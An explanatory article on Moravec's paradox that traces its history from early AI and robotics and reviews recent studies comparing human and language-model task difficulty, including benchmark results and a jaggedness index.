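# Moravec's paradox and why AI skills do not follow the human pattern

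## What Moravec observed

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks easy for people can be hard for machines, and the reverse. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who described it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Others in artificial intelligence (AI) made much the same point in the 1980s, notably Marvin Minsky and Rodney Brooks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but Moravec's wording lasted. He wrote that it was "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult-level performance" at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

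The passage began as a defence of roboticists. *On logic and generative AI* (2024), a dialogue about logic and present-day AI models, reprints the lines that lead up to it. In the early 1970s, as Moravec remembered it, some of the people who had written successful reasoning programs suspected that robotics was doing badly because it attracted weaker minds. He compared this to the snobbery between theorists and experimentalists in physics. His answer was that the roboticists had the harder problem, and that hardly anyone could see this because all human beings are so good at seeing and moving. Abstract thought, by contrast, is "not all that intrinsically difficult; it just seems so when we do it". (He put this down to evolution, which has had far longer to work on eyes and limbs than on algebra.)

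The 1988 claim is fairly narrow. It concerns the computers of its time and covers only perception and movement, though many other things are also easy for people. Moravec did not think the gap would last. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he sketched four generations of robots, the last of which would have most human abilities some time between 2030 and 2040. Later writers have broadened the claim. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) cites the 1988 book for a version that includes socializing and recognizing emotions. Moravec's own list was once longer too, and included language, which would not be on it today. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he wrote that computers were at their worst at "seeing, hearing, language and common sense reasoning".

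### The early programs and the early robots

The first AI programs had done well. Moravec's *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) lists as early successes the Logic Theorist of 1956, which proved theorems in logic, and Herbert Gelernter's program, which proved theorems in geometry. By 1965 computers were also solving calculus problems and playing good checkers. In August 1978 a chess program from Northwestern University won a serious game against David Levy, an international master who had bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years. Levy still won the match and the bet, but by a smaller margin than he had expected.

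Results like these made it natural to suppose that only the programs remained to be written. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. According to Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), people in AI laboratories commonly believed that their existing computers could cover any human skill, given the right program. Computer vision researchers had a different impression, because a single image filled their machines' memory and serious analysis of it took hours.

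From about 1965 researchers began to connect cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. Still "flushed with the success of the original AI programs", as Moravec (1984) put it in *Robots That Rove*, they saw the robots as a richer medium for the same kind of reasoning. But a camera picture reaches a computer as a grid of numbers, one for the shade or colour of each point, and a good picture needs about a million of them. Nothing in the grid marks where a teacup stops and the table starts. The first programs looked only for bright cubical blocks on a dark tabletop. They ran on more powerful computers than those that had managed chess and calculus, but they located and grabbed a block only some of the time. The best robot programs of the early 1970s took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, a performance that Moravec rated far below that of a six-month-old child.

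The robot Shakey, which the research institute SRI built in California around 1970, showed both halves of the paradox. Its planning program, STRIPS, could work out that, to push a block off a platform, the robot should find a wedge, push it against the platform as a ramp and drive up it. In 1984 Moravec still called STRIPS unmatched. But Shakey's vision program needed about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a scene that contained only clean walls and a few large smooth objects.

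Shakey hardly offered a fair comparison, since its creators cared mainly about reasoning and left vision mostly to staff engineers and undergraduates, who coded it inefficiently. The Stanford Cart is better evidence, because perception was the whole point of the project and Moravec himself worked on it for years. The Cart crossed a cluttered room in one-metre steps and computed for about fifteen minutes before each one, so a twenty-metre course took five hours, which was also how long its batteries lasted. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, reports that the shadows cast by the sun moved so far during a run that the program lost track of the robot's position. Brooks noted that in Shakey, the Cart and a similar robot in Toulouse, perceiving the world and building a model of it took much of the computing time, while planning and acting took relatively little.

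### What researchers counted as intelligence

The surprise came partly from what the field thought intelligence was. Brooks argued that traditional AI approached intelligence through thought and reason, which people know about only by introspection. In his 2002 book *Flesh and Machines*, he wrote that early researchers had identified intelligence with whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess or proving theorems. They did not count telling a coffee cup from a chair, or walking from the bedroom to the living room, because a child of four or five does these things without effort. Brooks preferred to think of intelligence as "the sort of stuff that humans do, pretty much all the time", most of which is routine activity in a changing world and involves little problem-solving.

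Simon held the opposite view. Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his claim that everything of interest in cognition happens above 100 milliseconds, which he described as the time it takes to recognize your mother. On this view, the process of recognition is of little interest.

Snobbery is only part of the explanation. In a paper of about 1948, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, considered building a thinking machine with a body, including cameras and microphones. He decided it was impractical and preferred to start with games and codebreaking because they "require little contact with the outside world". Learning languages seemed to him to depend too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible. Turing had thus identified the senses and movement as the hard part forty years before *Mind Children*, and the field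 spent its first decades mostly on the easier problems.

Minsky explained why people misjudge which mental tasks are hard. In the late 1960s he and Seymour Papert set out to build a robot, Builder, that could stack children's blocks using a mechanical hand and a television camera. It took them and their students several years and hundreds of small programs. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, Minsky gives the example of the rule that a builder should not take its next block from the tower it is building. This is common sense to a person, but the robot's designers had to deal with it explicitly, along with many other things no one had thought of as problems. Minsky concluded that everyday tasks were often more complicated than the puzzles and games that adults consider hard, and that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". People notice a mental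 process mainly when it goes wrong, so the effort a task seems to take is poor evidence of how complicated the process behind it is.

By 1994 the point had become a slogan. The psychologist Steven Pinker (1994) wrote in *The Language Instinct* that the main lesson of thirty-five years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". His examples of a four-year-old's abilities that engineers had failed to reproduce included recognizing a face, lifting a pencil, walking across a room and answering a question. Answering a question goes beyond Moravec's sentence, because Pinker had in mind questions that require no perception or movement, such as whether Chicago is bigger than a breadbox or whether Susan's head goes with her when she goes to the store. The slogan also drops the reference to the computers of a particular decade. Taken literally, it is a general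 law about difficulty, a much larger claim than Moravec made in 1988.

### A strong reading and a weak reading

People who invoke the paradox today may mean either of two things. The strong reading is that human and machine difficulty are negatively correlated, so the harder a task is for people, the easier it tends to be for machines. The weak reading is that the correlation is close to zero, so knowing how hard a task is for people does little to help predict how hard it is for machines. Both readings contradict the everyday assumption that the correlation is positive, which Mitchell lists among the fallacies of AI research under the name "Easy things are easy and hard things are hard".

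Human difficulty can mean how often people fail at a task, how long they take, or how much training they need. The table below uses time and training. All four of its tasks come from Moravec's 1978 and 1991 essays.

| Task | For people | For machines of the time | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing the digits of pi | Hard: William Shanks spent several years on 707 digits, and all after the 527th were wrong | Easy: over a billion digits in 1989 | Opposite |
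| Finding and picking up a few blocks | Easy: no schooling needed | Hard: hours of work and frequent failure | Opposite |
| Checking whether a screw is at the end of a shaft | Easy: a glance | Feasible by 1978 | Same |
| Cooking a gourmet meal from fresh ingredients | Hard: long practice | Out of reach in 1991; a job for future robots | Same |

If the strong reading is right, tasks like the first two should be common and tasks like the last two rare. If the weak reading is right, all four kinds should turn up, in no particular proportion. Reversing the human ranking would predict what machines will do next under the strong reading, but the ranking would be no use for prediction under the weak one. Four tasks picked by hand cannot show which reading is right, and a larger set would have the same problem if the person picking it already had the paradox in mind. Later sections test both readings.

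### Language models and their profiles

Much of the recent evidence concerns language models, which are very unlike Shakey. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The program is a neural network, a large number of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. In the basic version that Brooks describes in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds the results and squeezes the sum into a number between zero and one.

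Training means adjusting the weights. When the network gives a wrong output, a procedure called back-propagation works backward through its layers and estimates how much a change in each weight would alter the error. Each weight is then moved a little in the direction that reduces the error. In Brooks's example, a network that labels pictures, the trainers need millions of images whose contents they already know. For a language model, the text itself supplies the right answer, which is the next token. If the model gave that token probability *p*, its penalty is −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is near one and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Developers reduce the average penalty over an enormous body of text. Turing's guess about languages was wrong on this point, since models could learn them from text alone.

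A second stage, reinforcement learning, works on whole answers. The model makes many attempts at a task, people or programs score them, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. No one writes down the steps for a particular skill at either stage, whereas the programmers who built the early theorem provers had to.

Researchers mostly use benchmarks to find out what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and the usual score is the percentage a system gets right. Researchers can use these scores to compare systems with each other and, where people have taken the same test, with people. Once the best systems score close to the maximum, the benchmark is saturated, meaning researchers can no longer use it to tell those systems apart.

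A system's capability profile is the set of its scores across many different tasks. In 1991, Moravec sketched a rough profile of the average computer. He estimated that it was a million times more powerful than a human being at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess and theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. These figures are guesses about computing power rather than actual scores, but they imply a trillion-fold difference between the computer's best and worst areas relative to humans.

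Jaggedness is how far a system's strengths and weaknesses depart from the human pattern, a usage that owes much to a 2023 experiment with management consultants. Nearly every adult is better at recognizing faces than at multiplying six-digit numbers, so a machine with the same imbalance would be uneven but not jagged. Carnegie Mellon's chess computers of around 1990 were jagged because they played at grandmaster level when someone typed in the moves, while the only machines then available for finding and moving the actual pieces were complicated and unreliable.

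This sort of contrast now appears even without a robot. In the dialogue *On logic and generative AI*, one speaker finds it ironic that Gemini, Google's family of AI models, does impressive intellectual work but misses obvious things about the physical world. The other replies that this is Moravec's paradox again. The older contrast also remains. In January 2026, *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* still described grasping an object as one of the tasks that take intense computation, and chess and mathematics as fairly easy for computers.

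## Whether human difficulty predicts machine difficulty

People usually support Moravec's paradox with examples, and they tend to remember the ones that surprised them. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) objected in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody had ever tested the claim itself. Testing it would mean rating how hard each task in a sample is for people and for machines, then plotting one rating against the other. The result would depend heavily on the choice of tasks.

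### The tasks nobody talks about

Narayanan argues that AI researchers pay attention to only two of the four combinations of human and machine difficulty. Tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines, such as playing soccer, attract researchers because people show that a solution exists. Tasks that are hard for people but easy for machines include searching the web, which companies spend heavily to make faster and better. Tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring an image's brightness or playing tic-tac-toe, generate little excitement, though programmers deal with thousands of them. Tasks that are hard for both, such as picking hit songs and predicting stock prices, mostly attract junk research.

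Suppose, as a made-up example, that there are 400 tasks, 100 each of four types, and that people notice all the surprising ones but only a tenth of the rest.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 100 tasks, 10 noticed | 100 tasks, 100 noticed |
| Hard for people | 100 tasks, 100 noticed | 100 tasks, 10 noticed |

For a two-by-two table, the correlation is (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)), where a and d are the counts in the cells where people and machines agree, and b and c are the counts in the cells where they disagree. With all 400 tasks, ad equals bc and the correlation is 0. With only the 220 tasks that people notice, it is (10 × 10 − 100 × 100) / (110 × 110), or about −0.82. The weak reading is exactly true in this imaginary world, but anyone who judges by the memorable cases will believe the strong reading.

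This removes the usual support for the strong reading, but it does not establish the weak reading, because the cell sizes are made up. No one has a list of all tasks, and it is unclear what would count as one, since addition could be a single task or a separate task for every pair of numbers. If the list included every dull job that programmers have automated, the true correlation might well be positive.

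Contributors to AI forums have defended the weak reading along similar lines. They point out that the famous examples show that a task can be easy for people without being easy for machines, which is a much smaller claim than that it will be hard for machines. Erdil (2024) likewise wrote in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that human difficulty "at best weakly correlates" with difficulty for AI. But the two examples that follow this claim, multiplying ten-digit numbers mentally and drawing boxes around the cats in a photograph, both come from the surprising half of the table.

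In 1983, five years before *Mind Children*, Allen Newell, who had worked with Simon on the Logic Theorist, called it a "myth" that higher reasoning is easy to automate and that the abilities people share with animals are very hard. Because of its date, the remark cannot be a refutation of Moravec, though people sometimes cite it as one. Newell was describing a split between two groups of researchers from about 1955 to 1965. One group wrote programs that solved problems, and the other built systems that recognized patterns such as letters or speech. The problem-solvers thought recognition was intellectually shallow. According to Newell, the myth arose in response and treated recognition as the foundation of intelligence and problem-solving as a mere add-on. Newell belonged to the problem-solving camp and offered no evidence that the belief was false, so his remark is useful mainly as a sign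 that the belief suited one side of a professional rivalry.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a proper test. Its benchmark, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, consists of short questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

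The team first wrote 321 "seed" questions across 23 skills, such as counting objects, sorting a list or obeying a formatting rule. A seed had to be easy to explain, solvable by common sense or by looking, and absurd for an advanced model to get wrong. At least one of five models available in the spring of 2026 also had to fail it at least once in four attempts. The team then wrote variants of each seed that changed the names, wording or layout but kept the underlying task. They dropped six seeds because they could not write enough variants that a model got wrong, which left 315.

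Four raters attempted each of the 315 seeds with pen and paper, without a calculator, a search engine or AI. They got 80.3% of their answers right, and a typical seed took a minute and a half. The team dropped 64 families (a family is a seed with its variants) because fewer than three of the four raters had solved the seed. They dropped another 115 after an audit found ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and variants that altered the task. The final exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The raters had scored 90.8% on the seeds that remained.

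Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools. The ordinary score, single-try accuracy, is the share of right answers. To measure reliability, Kelly and colleagues calculated the probability that four attempts, drawn at random from the six, are all correct. If *c* of the six answers are right, this probability is C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *n*. Six right answers give 1, five give 1/3, and four give 1/15. Multiplying the probabilities for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 attempts are right. A single mistake can lower this score sharply. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family has a single-try accuracy of 96%, but a 16-try score of 33%.

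The five best models got 96 to 98% of single attempts right and averaged 85.8% on all 16 tries. The table shows five of the 18 models, including the best and worst.

| Model | Single try, all questions | 16 tries, all families | 16 tries, mathematics and algorithms | 16 tries, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
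| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

(Refusals to answer account for about four points of Claude Opus 5.5's shortfall on the 16-try measure.)

Part of the drop occurs because sixteen successes in a row are less likely than one. But if a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get through 16 attempts only 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61% of the time, far less than the actual 85.8%, so the errors must cluster. If a model instead always failed the same 3% of questions and never failed the others, and those questions were scattered at random, it would pass a family of four about 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time, which is much closer to the actual figure.

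Failures cluster around particular questions more than around skills. Each of the 12 best models failed only one question in 61% to 85% of the families where it failed any, and answered the other three correctly all six times. Gemini 4 Carbon's 16-try score of 80.5% is barely above the 77.4% it would get if failing one question had no bearing on the rest of the family. Models from different companies also often fail the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which accounted for 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three questions together had only 11 failures. Whether a model can count objects or judge positions therefore depends heavily on the individual picture.

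The top models did better than the people. They got 96 to 98% of single attempts right, against 90.8% for the raters on the seeds, and the raters' figure is inflated because the team had removed the seeds that people found hardest. The raters answered each question only once, so there is no human score to compare with the models' 16-try score. The exam shows that the best models make some errors that most people would not, but it gives no reason to think that everyday questions in general are still too hard for these models.

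### A negative correlation and its limits

People and models struggled with different kinds of task. On the 315 candidate seeds, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematics and algorithms (76%), with reasoning and language at 77%. On the final seeds, the models averaged 98% in mathematics and algorithms and 83% in vision. Kelly and colleagues also ranked 19 narrower categories by human accuracy and by model accuracy. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was −0.64, on a scale where 1 means they match, −1 means one reverses the other and values near 0 mean they are unrelated. Logical deduction was the worst category for people, but models almost always got it right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest categories for people and among the hardest for models.

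This is better evidence for the strong reading than any list of anecdotes. If the two rankings were unrelated, a rank correlation this large across 19 categories would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But the sample of tasks has the problem Narayanan described. The team threw out questions that its panel of models never missed and never considered questions that demand real expertise, so two of the four cells are empty or nearly empty by design. The team also aimed the exam at the weaknesses of models from spring 2026, although 16 of the 18 models that took it came out after the team finished collecting questions.

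A second limitation is that the human accuracies cover all 315 candidate seeds, while the model accuracies cover only the 136 that survived the filters. A category could change rank just because the audit removed its worst questions. Kelly and colleagues therefore compare the order of the categories, not the percentages. They also report that the five models from the writing stage show the same order of broad categories on all 315 seeds, which makes the mismatch less worrying. The samples are still small, since a category needed only five seeds to count, which means as few as 20 human answers.

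A reviewer attributed 244 of the humans' 248 wrong answers to the raters and four to flaws in the questions. On one question, three of the four raters left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence. On another, three of the four named a real treaty when the question concerned an event that had never happened. Human difficulty here means the error rate on a single unaided try, often at a fiddly clerical task. Calculus and chess are difficult in a different sense, because most people cannot do them at all without training.

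How a model's scores rank across categories may also depend on how much it reasons, that is, how much working it writes out before it answers. At high effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's 16-try score was 97.5% in mathematics and algorithms and 69.9% in vision. At low effort, the scores were 55.1% and 66.8%. With little reasoning, this model did better at vision than at mathematics, as the people did. The order reversed at high effort because the extra reasoning raised its mathematics score far more than its vision score.

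The results for single questions differ from those for categories. Kelly and colleagues found that models did no better on the 86 seeds that all four raters solved (89% correct) than on the 50 that three raters solved (93%). On 60 of the 86, at least one model failed at least once. This gives the weak reading little support, because four raters are too few to separate easy questions from slightly harder ones. If 90% of people can solve a question, all four raters will get it right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and exactly three will about 29% of the time. If every question were that hard, chance alone would split the questions solved by four or three raters roughly 69 to 31, and the actual split was 63 to 37. Much of the apparent difference in human difficulty is therefore probably noise, which left little for the models' errors to correlate with.

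### Studies that find some agreement

In older models, human difficulty predicted machine difficulty fairly well. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and editing tasks such as rearranging a timetable. They scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, to represent the percentage of average people who would fail it. The score depended on the number of carries for addition and the number of letters for anagrams. They calibrated the scores with a study of human expectations, so the scores measure how hard people think a question is more than how often they fail it. As the score rose, the models' accuracy fell in nearly every case.

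Yet almost no questions were easy enough for the models to answer reliably. Zhou and colleagues describe models that can add numbers of 50 digits or more but fail to add 3913 and 92. Science was an exception, with GPT-4 nearly perfect on a range of easy questions. Overall, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. These models are obsolete and today's make far fewer mistakes, but errors can still become more common as tasks get harder for people without disappearing on the easy ones.

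Newer studies of word puzzles also find a positive relationship. For *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote puzzles in which three clues point to different meanings of one Dutch word. The answer *advocaat*, for instance, fits a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a lawyer. Three people attempted each of 200 puzzles and got 54% right overall. The table shows how often three models solved the puzzles, grouped by how many of the three people had solved them.

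| Model | No one solved it (43 puzzles) | One person (47) | Two people (53) | All three (57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

All three models did better on puzzles that more people had solved, partly because rare words are hard for both people and models. The answer's frequency in Dutch news text had a rank correlation of 0.45 with model accuracy and 0.34 with human success. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved nearly three-quarters of the puzzles that none of the three people solved. Van Noord and Voors examined these puzzles and found no single cause. Knowing that nobody had solved a puzzle would help to rank its difficulty against other puzzles, but it would be a poor reason to expect this model to fail.

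Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, had far better human data. They used 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*, in which players make words of at least four letters from a set of seven, always including one particular letter. For each puzzle, they knew how many of 10,000 players had found each word (some with the help of hints), and they compared these counts with how often three families of models missed the word. The rank correlations ran from 0.28 to 0.42. Squaring them gives the share of the variation in the models' ranking of the words that human difficulty accounts for, which is only about 8 to 18%.

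One exception is the word "data", which about 91% of players found but 94% of the models' answers missed. The high miss rate is partly due to weak models, since 30 of the 39 set-ups in the study used Qwen3 models, and even the largest of these found fewer than a quarter of the valid words. But even if every success with "data" came from the nine stronger set-ups, they would have found it only about a quarter of the time, whereas the best of them found 68% of all words. So "data" does seem to be unusually hard for models as well as unusually easy for people.

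The highest correlation comes from a study of confusing sentences. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested people and 31 models on seven grammatical structures that often mislead readers. Four were types of garden-path sentence, which invite a wrong interpretation at first. An example is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". The question was whether the man hunted the deer, and the expected answer was no. People saw the words one at a time, for half a second each, and had five seconds to answer. They got only 28.3% right, worse than guessing would achieve on the yes-or-no questions that made up most of the test.

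Within families of openly available models, the order of difficulty of the seven structures was generally closer to the human order in larger models. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest rank correlation, 0.93, which means its order matched the human one except for two swapped pairs of neighbours. The match is close, but it rests on only seven structures and is the best result from a large set of models. Garden-path sentences were the main source of disagreement between models and people. GPT-5 at low reasoning effort answered 93.7% of questions correctly on the other structures but only 46.8% on garden-path sentences, whereas the two groups were closer in difficulty for people.

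Amouyal and colleagues also compared each confusing sentence with a plain version. People did better on the plain one. Models did too, unless they were so weak that they failed both or so strong that they passed both. This limits any study that correlates human and machine difficulty, because a correlation needs variation. Once a model gets nearly everything right, its few errors provide little evidence about how the two are related.

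### Similar tasks and dissimilar tasks

People and models partly agree about which Dutch puzzles are hard, but disagree about whether logic is harder than counting mugs. One explanation, also from the forum discussions, is that difficulty has more than one scale. People and machines might rank the items within a set of picture questions in much the same order, and likewise within a set of logic questions. But machines could still find the picture questions harder as a group than the logic questions, while people find the opposite. A study that mixes the two groups could then report a correlation near zero, or a negative one, despite plenty of agreement within each group.

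The sentence study fits this account. People and models agreed more closely when Amouyal and colleagues looked only at garden-path structures, or only at the others, than when they looked at all seven structures together. *FriendBench* (2026) is another example, in which people and 26 models judged from text, audio or video whether two speakers were friends or strangers. Across 96 pairs of speakers, human and model difficulty correlated strongly for audio, moderately for video and only marginally for text. But in text, people and models leaned toward opposite answers, so friends were relatively easy for one and strangers for the other. This masked their agreement about which pairs of friends were hard to judge and which pairs of strangers were.

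Other results are less clear, often because the researchers had no direct measure of human difficulty. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimates how hard each question in six benchmarks was for machines, using the results of more than 4,000 language models on each benchmark. It uses a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, which assigns an ability θ to each test-taker and a difficulty β to each question. The probability of a right answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)), so a test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance. The paper then compares β with labels such as school grade, expert rating, length and number of reasoning steps.

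Most of the correlations were weak or absent. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with machine difficulty on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but −0.08 on MATH, a set of harder problems. The data support the claim that these labels predict machine difficulty poorly, which is narrower than Kordi and colleagues' conclusion that language models and people find different things hard. More people do not always get a question wrong when it comes from a later school year, and a question with a long answer is not necessarily hard.

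*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of attempts to have AI grade pupils' short answers, found that how closely two human graders agreed on a question did not predict how closely a model agreed with the human grades. This result also calls for caution, since graders often disagree because the marking scheme is vague rather than because they find the grading hard.

Neither reading holds in general. Whether human and machine difficulty are positively or negatively correlated seems to depend largely on how similar the tasks are. Human difficulty is a weak but usable guide to whether to trust a model with a harder version of a task it already does well. It is much less helpful for predicting how a model that is good at one kind of task will do at another.

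### Measuring jaggedness

A correlation between rankings also leaves out the size of the differences. A model could put every task in the human order and still be far better than people at some and slightly worse at others. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose an index for this. The first step is to put all tasks on one scale, because a score out of 15 and a percentage mean nothing side by side. For task *i*, take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores spread:

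z = (x − μ) / σ

A z of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the average person. Computers can be so far ahead on some tasks that a single value would swamp the rest, so the next step is to clip z at a limit *C*, for example 3. Anything above 3 becomes 3 and anything below −3 becomes −3:

z′ = max(−C, min(C, z))

The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of these clipped values across the *N* tasks, where z̄′ is their mean:

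J = √( (1/N) Σ (z′ − z̄′)² )

It is 0 when the model is better than people by the same amount on every task, or worse by the same amount on every task. It reaches its maximum, *C*, when half the tasks are at the upper limit and half are at the lower. A model can therefore be much better or much worse than people and still be perfectly smooth.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two tests, the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

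| Model | AIME score (human mean 6.24, SD 3.5) | z | ARC-AGI-1 score (human mean 64.2%, SD 22.8) | z | Mean z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the two z values. It is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or about 1.50, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and (2.29 − 0.47) / 2, or 0.91, for its successor. The index fell by about 0.6, so on these two tests the newer model has a smoother profile as well as a higher average.

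These figures do not show that models are becoming less jagged, and Morris and colleagues present them only as an illustration. They cover only two tasks, and the gap between a different pair could just as easily have grown. The choice of tests also made a narrower gap likely. The AIME has 15 questions, so full marks correspond to a z of 2.50, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was already at 1.99. Scores had much less room to rise in mathematics than in visual reasoning, so almost any broad improvement would have narrowed the gap. Even a system with full marks on both tests would not count as smooth. It would have z values of 2.50 and 1.57, and hence an index of 0.47, because the human average is closer to full marks on the visual puzzles (64.2%) than on the AIME (about 42%).

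The index also depends on which people the models are compared with. The AIME figures come from people skilled in mathematics, while the ARC-AGI-1 figures describe people in general. If the models were compared with ordinary adults, both would probably reach the upper limit of 3 in mathematics, and the index would be about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro.

Tasks that nearly everyone can do create a further difficulty because σ is very small. Suppose people average 99% on a simple test, with a standard deviation of two points. A model that scores 93% has a z of −3, the lowest value allowed, while the same score on ARC-AGI-1 would give a z of 1.26. A few points lost on an easy task can therefore affect the index more than a large lead on a hard one, and a benchmark-maker could make the same model look smooth or jagged by changing the number of easy tasks.

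## Evolution and computing power as an explanation

Moravec explained the paradox by the history of the brain. In *Mind Children* he wrote that its sensory and motor parts hold "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world", whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. His argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection has had far longer to improve perception and movement than to improve abstract thought.
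2. The longer selection has worked on a skill, the better the brain is at it.
3. People do not notice mental processes that work well, so the old skills feel easy. Abstract thought feels hard because the brain is poor at it.
4. To match people, an engineer must therefore equal an excellent design in perception and movement, but only a mediocre one in abstract thought.

Machines should therefore reach the human level later in skills that feel effortless to people. "Hard for machines" means hard to do as well as people do. Even if chess were a very difficult game by any other standard, computers would overtake people early if people played it badly.

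The conclusion is weaker than the strong reading of the paradox. It gives a reason to expect old skills to be hard for machines, but no reason to expect every recent skill to be easy. For example, predicting stock prices is a recent skill that people are bad at, and it may be inherently hard for machines too.

### Estimating the brain's computing power

Moravec also put a number on "an excellent design" with an argument about computing power, first published in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated its signal as a picture with a million points. He assumed that the visual part of the brain was a thousand times as deep as the layer of nerve cells that performs one simple operation, such as detecting edges, and that the eye handles ten pictures a second. That makes 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 operations a second, each covering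 a whole picture. The PDP-10, a common computer in AI laboratories, would have needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec reduced this to about 100,000 because a program could skip some operations on some parts of the picture. From the number of nerve cells, he estimated that the whole brain had the computing power of about a million PDP-10s.

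His later versions began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it fairly well, and robot vision programs did similar work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the calculation in its final form. The retina reports on a million points about ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point:

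1,000,000 points × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions a second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second).

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec described how his estimates and dates had changed.

| Version | Step from eye to brain | Whole brain, operations a second | When affordable hardware would match it |
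|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | None; separate estimate from 40 billion nerve cells | About 10¹² (a million PDP-10s) | In about ten years, for a million dollars |
| 1988 | × 10,000, by number of nerve cells | 10¹³ | 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| 1998 | × 100,000, by volume | 10¹⁴ | Before 2030, for about $1,000 |

Moravec's estimate rose a hundredfold in 22 years, and his predicted date moved back by about 40 years. He switched from counting cells to comparing volume because nerve cells in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The early date had assumed a national effort like the Apollo programme, but no such effort took place.

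These figures explain the paradox. By Moravec's estimate, a person doing arithmetic performs less than one instruction a second, because the brain's enormous capacity is almost useless for the task. A 1-MIPS computer is therefore more than a million times faster at arithmetic, but has only a thousandth of a retina's computing power. Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape and computing power to a rising flood. Arithmetic and memorization lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. In 1998 he expected the flood to cover the peaks within half a century.

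The figures may also help explain why early robots performed poorly. General computing power grew about 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program had about 1 MIPS throughout, because each research group had less money and bought cheaper machines. If Moravec's final estimate is right, they were trying to reproduce human abilities with a hundred-millionth of the necessary power.

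### Problems with the estimate

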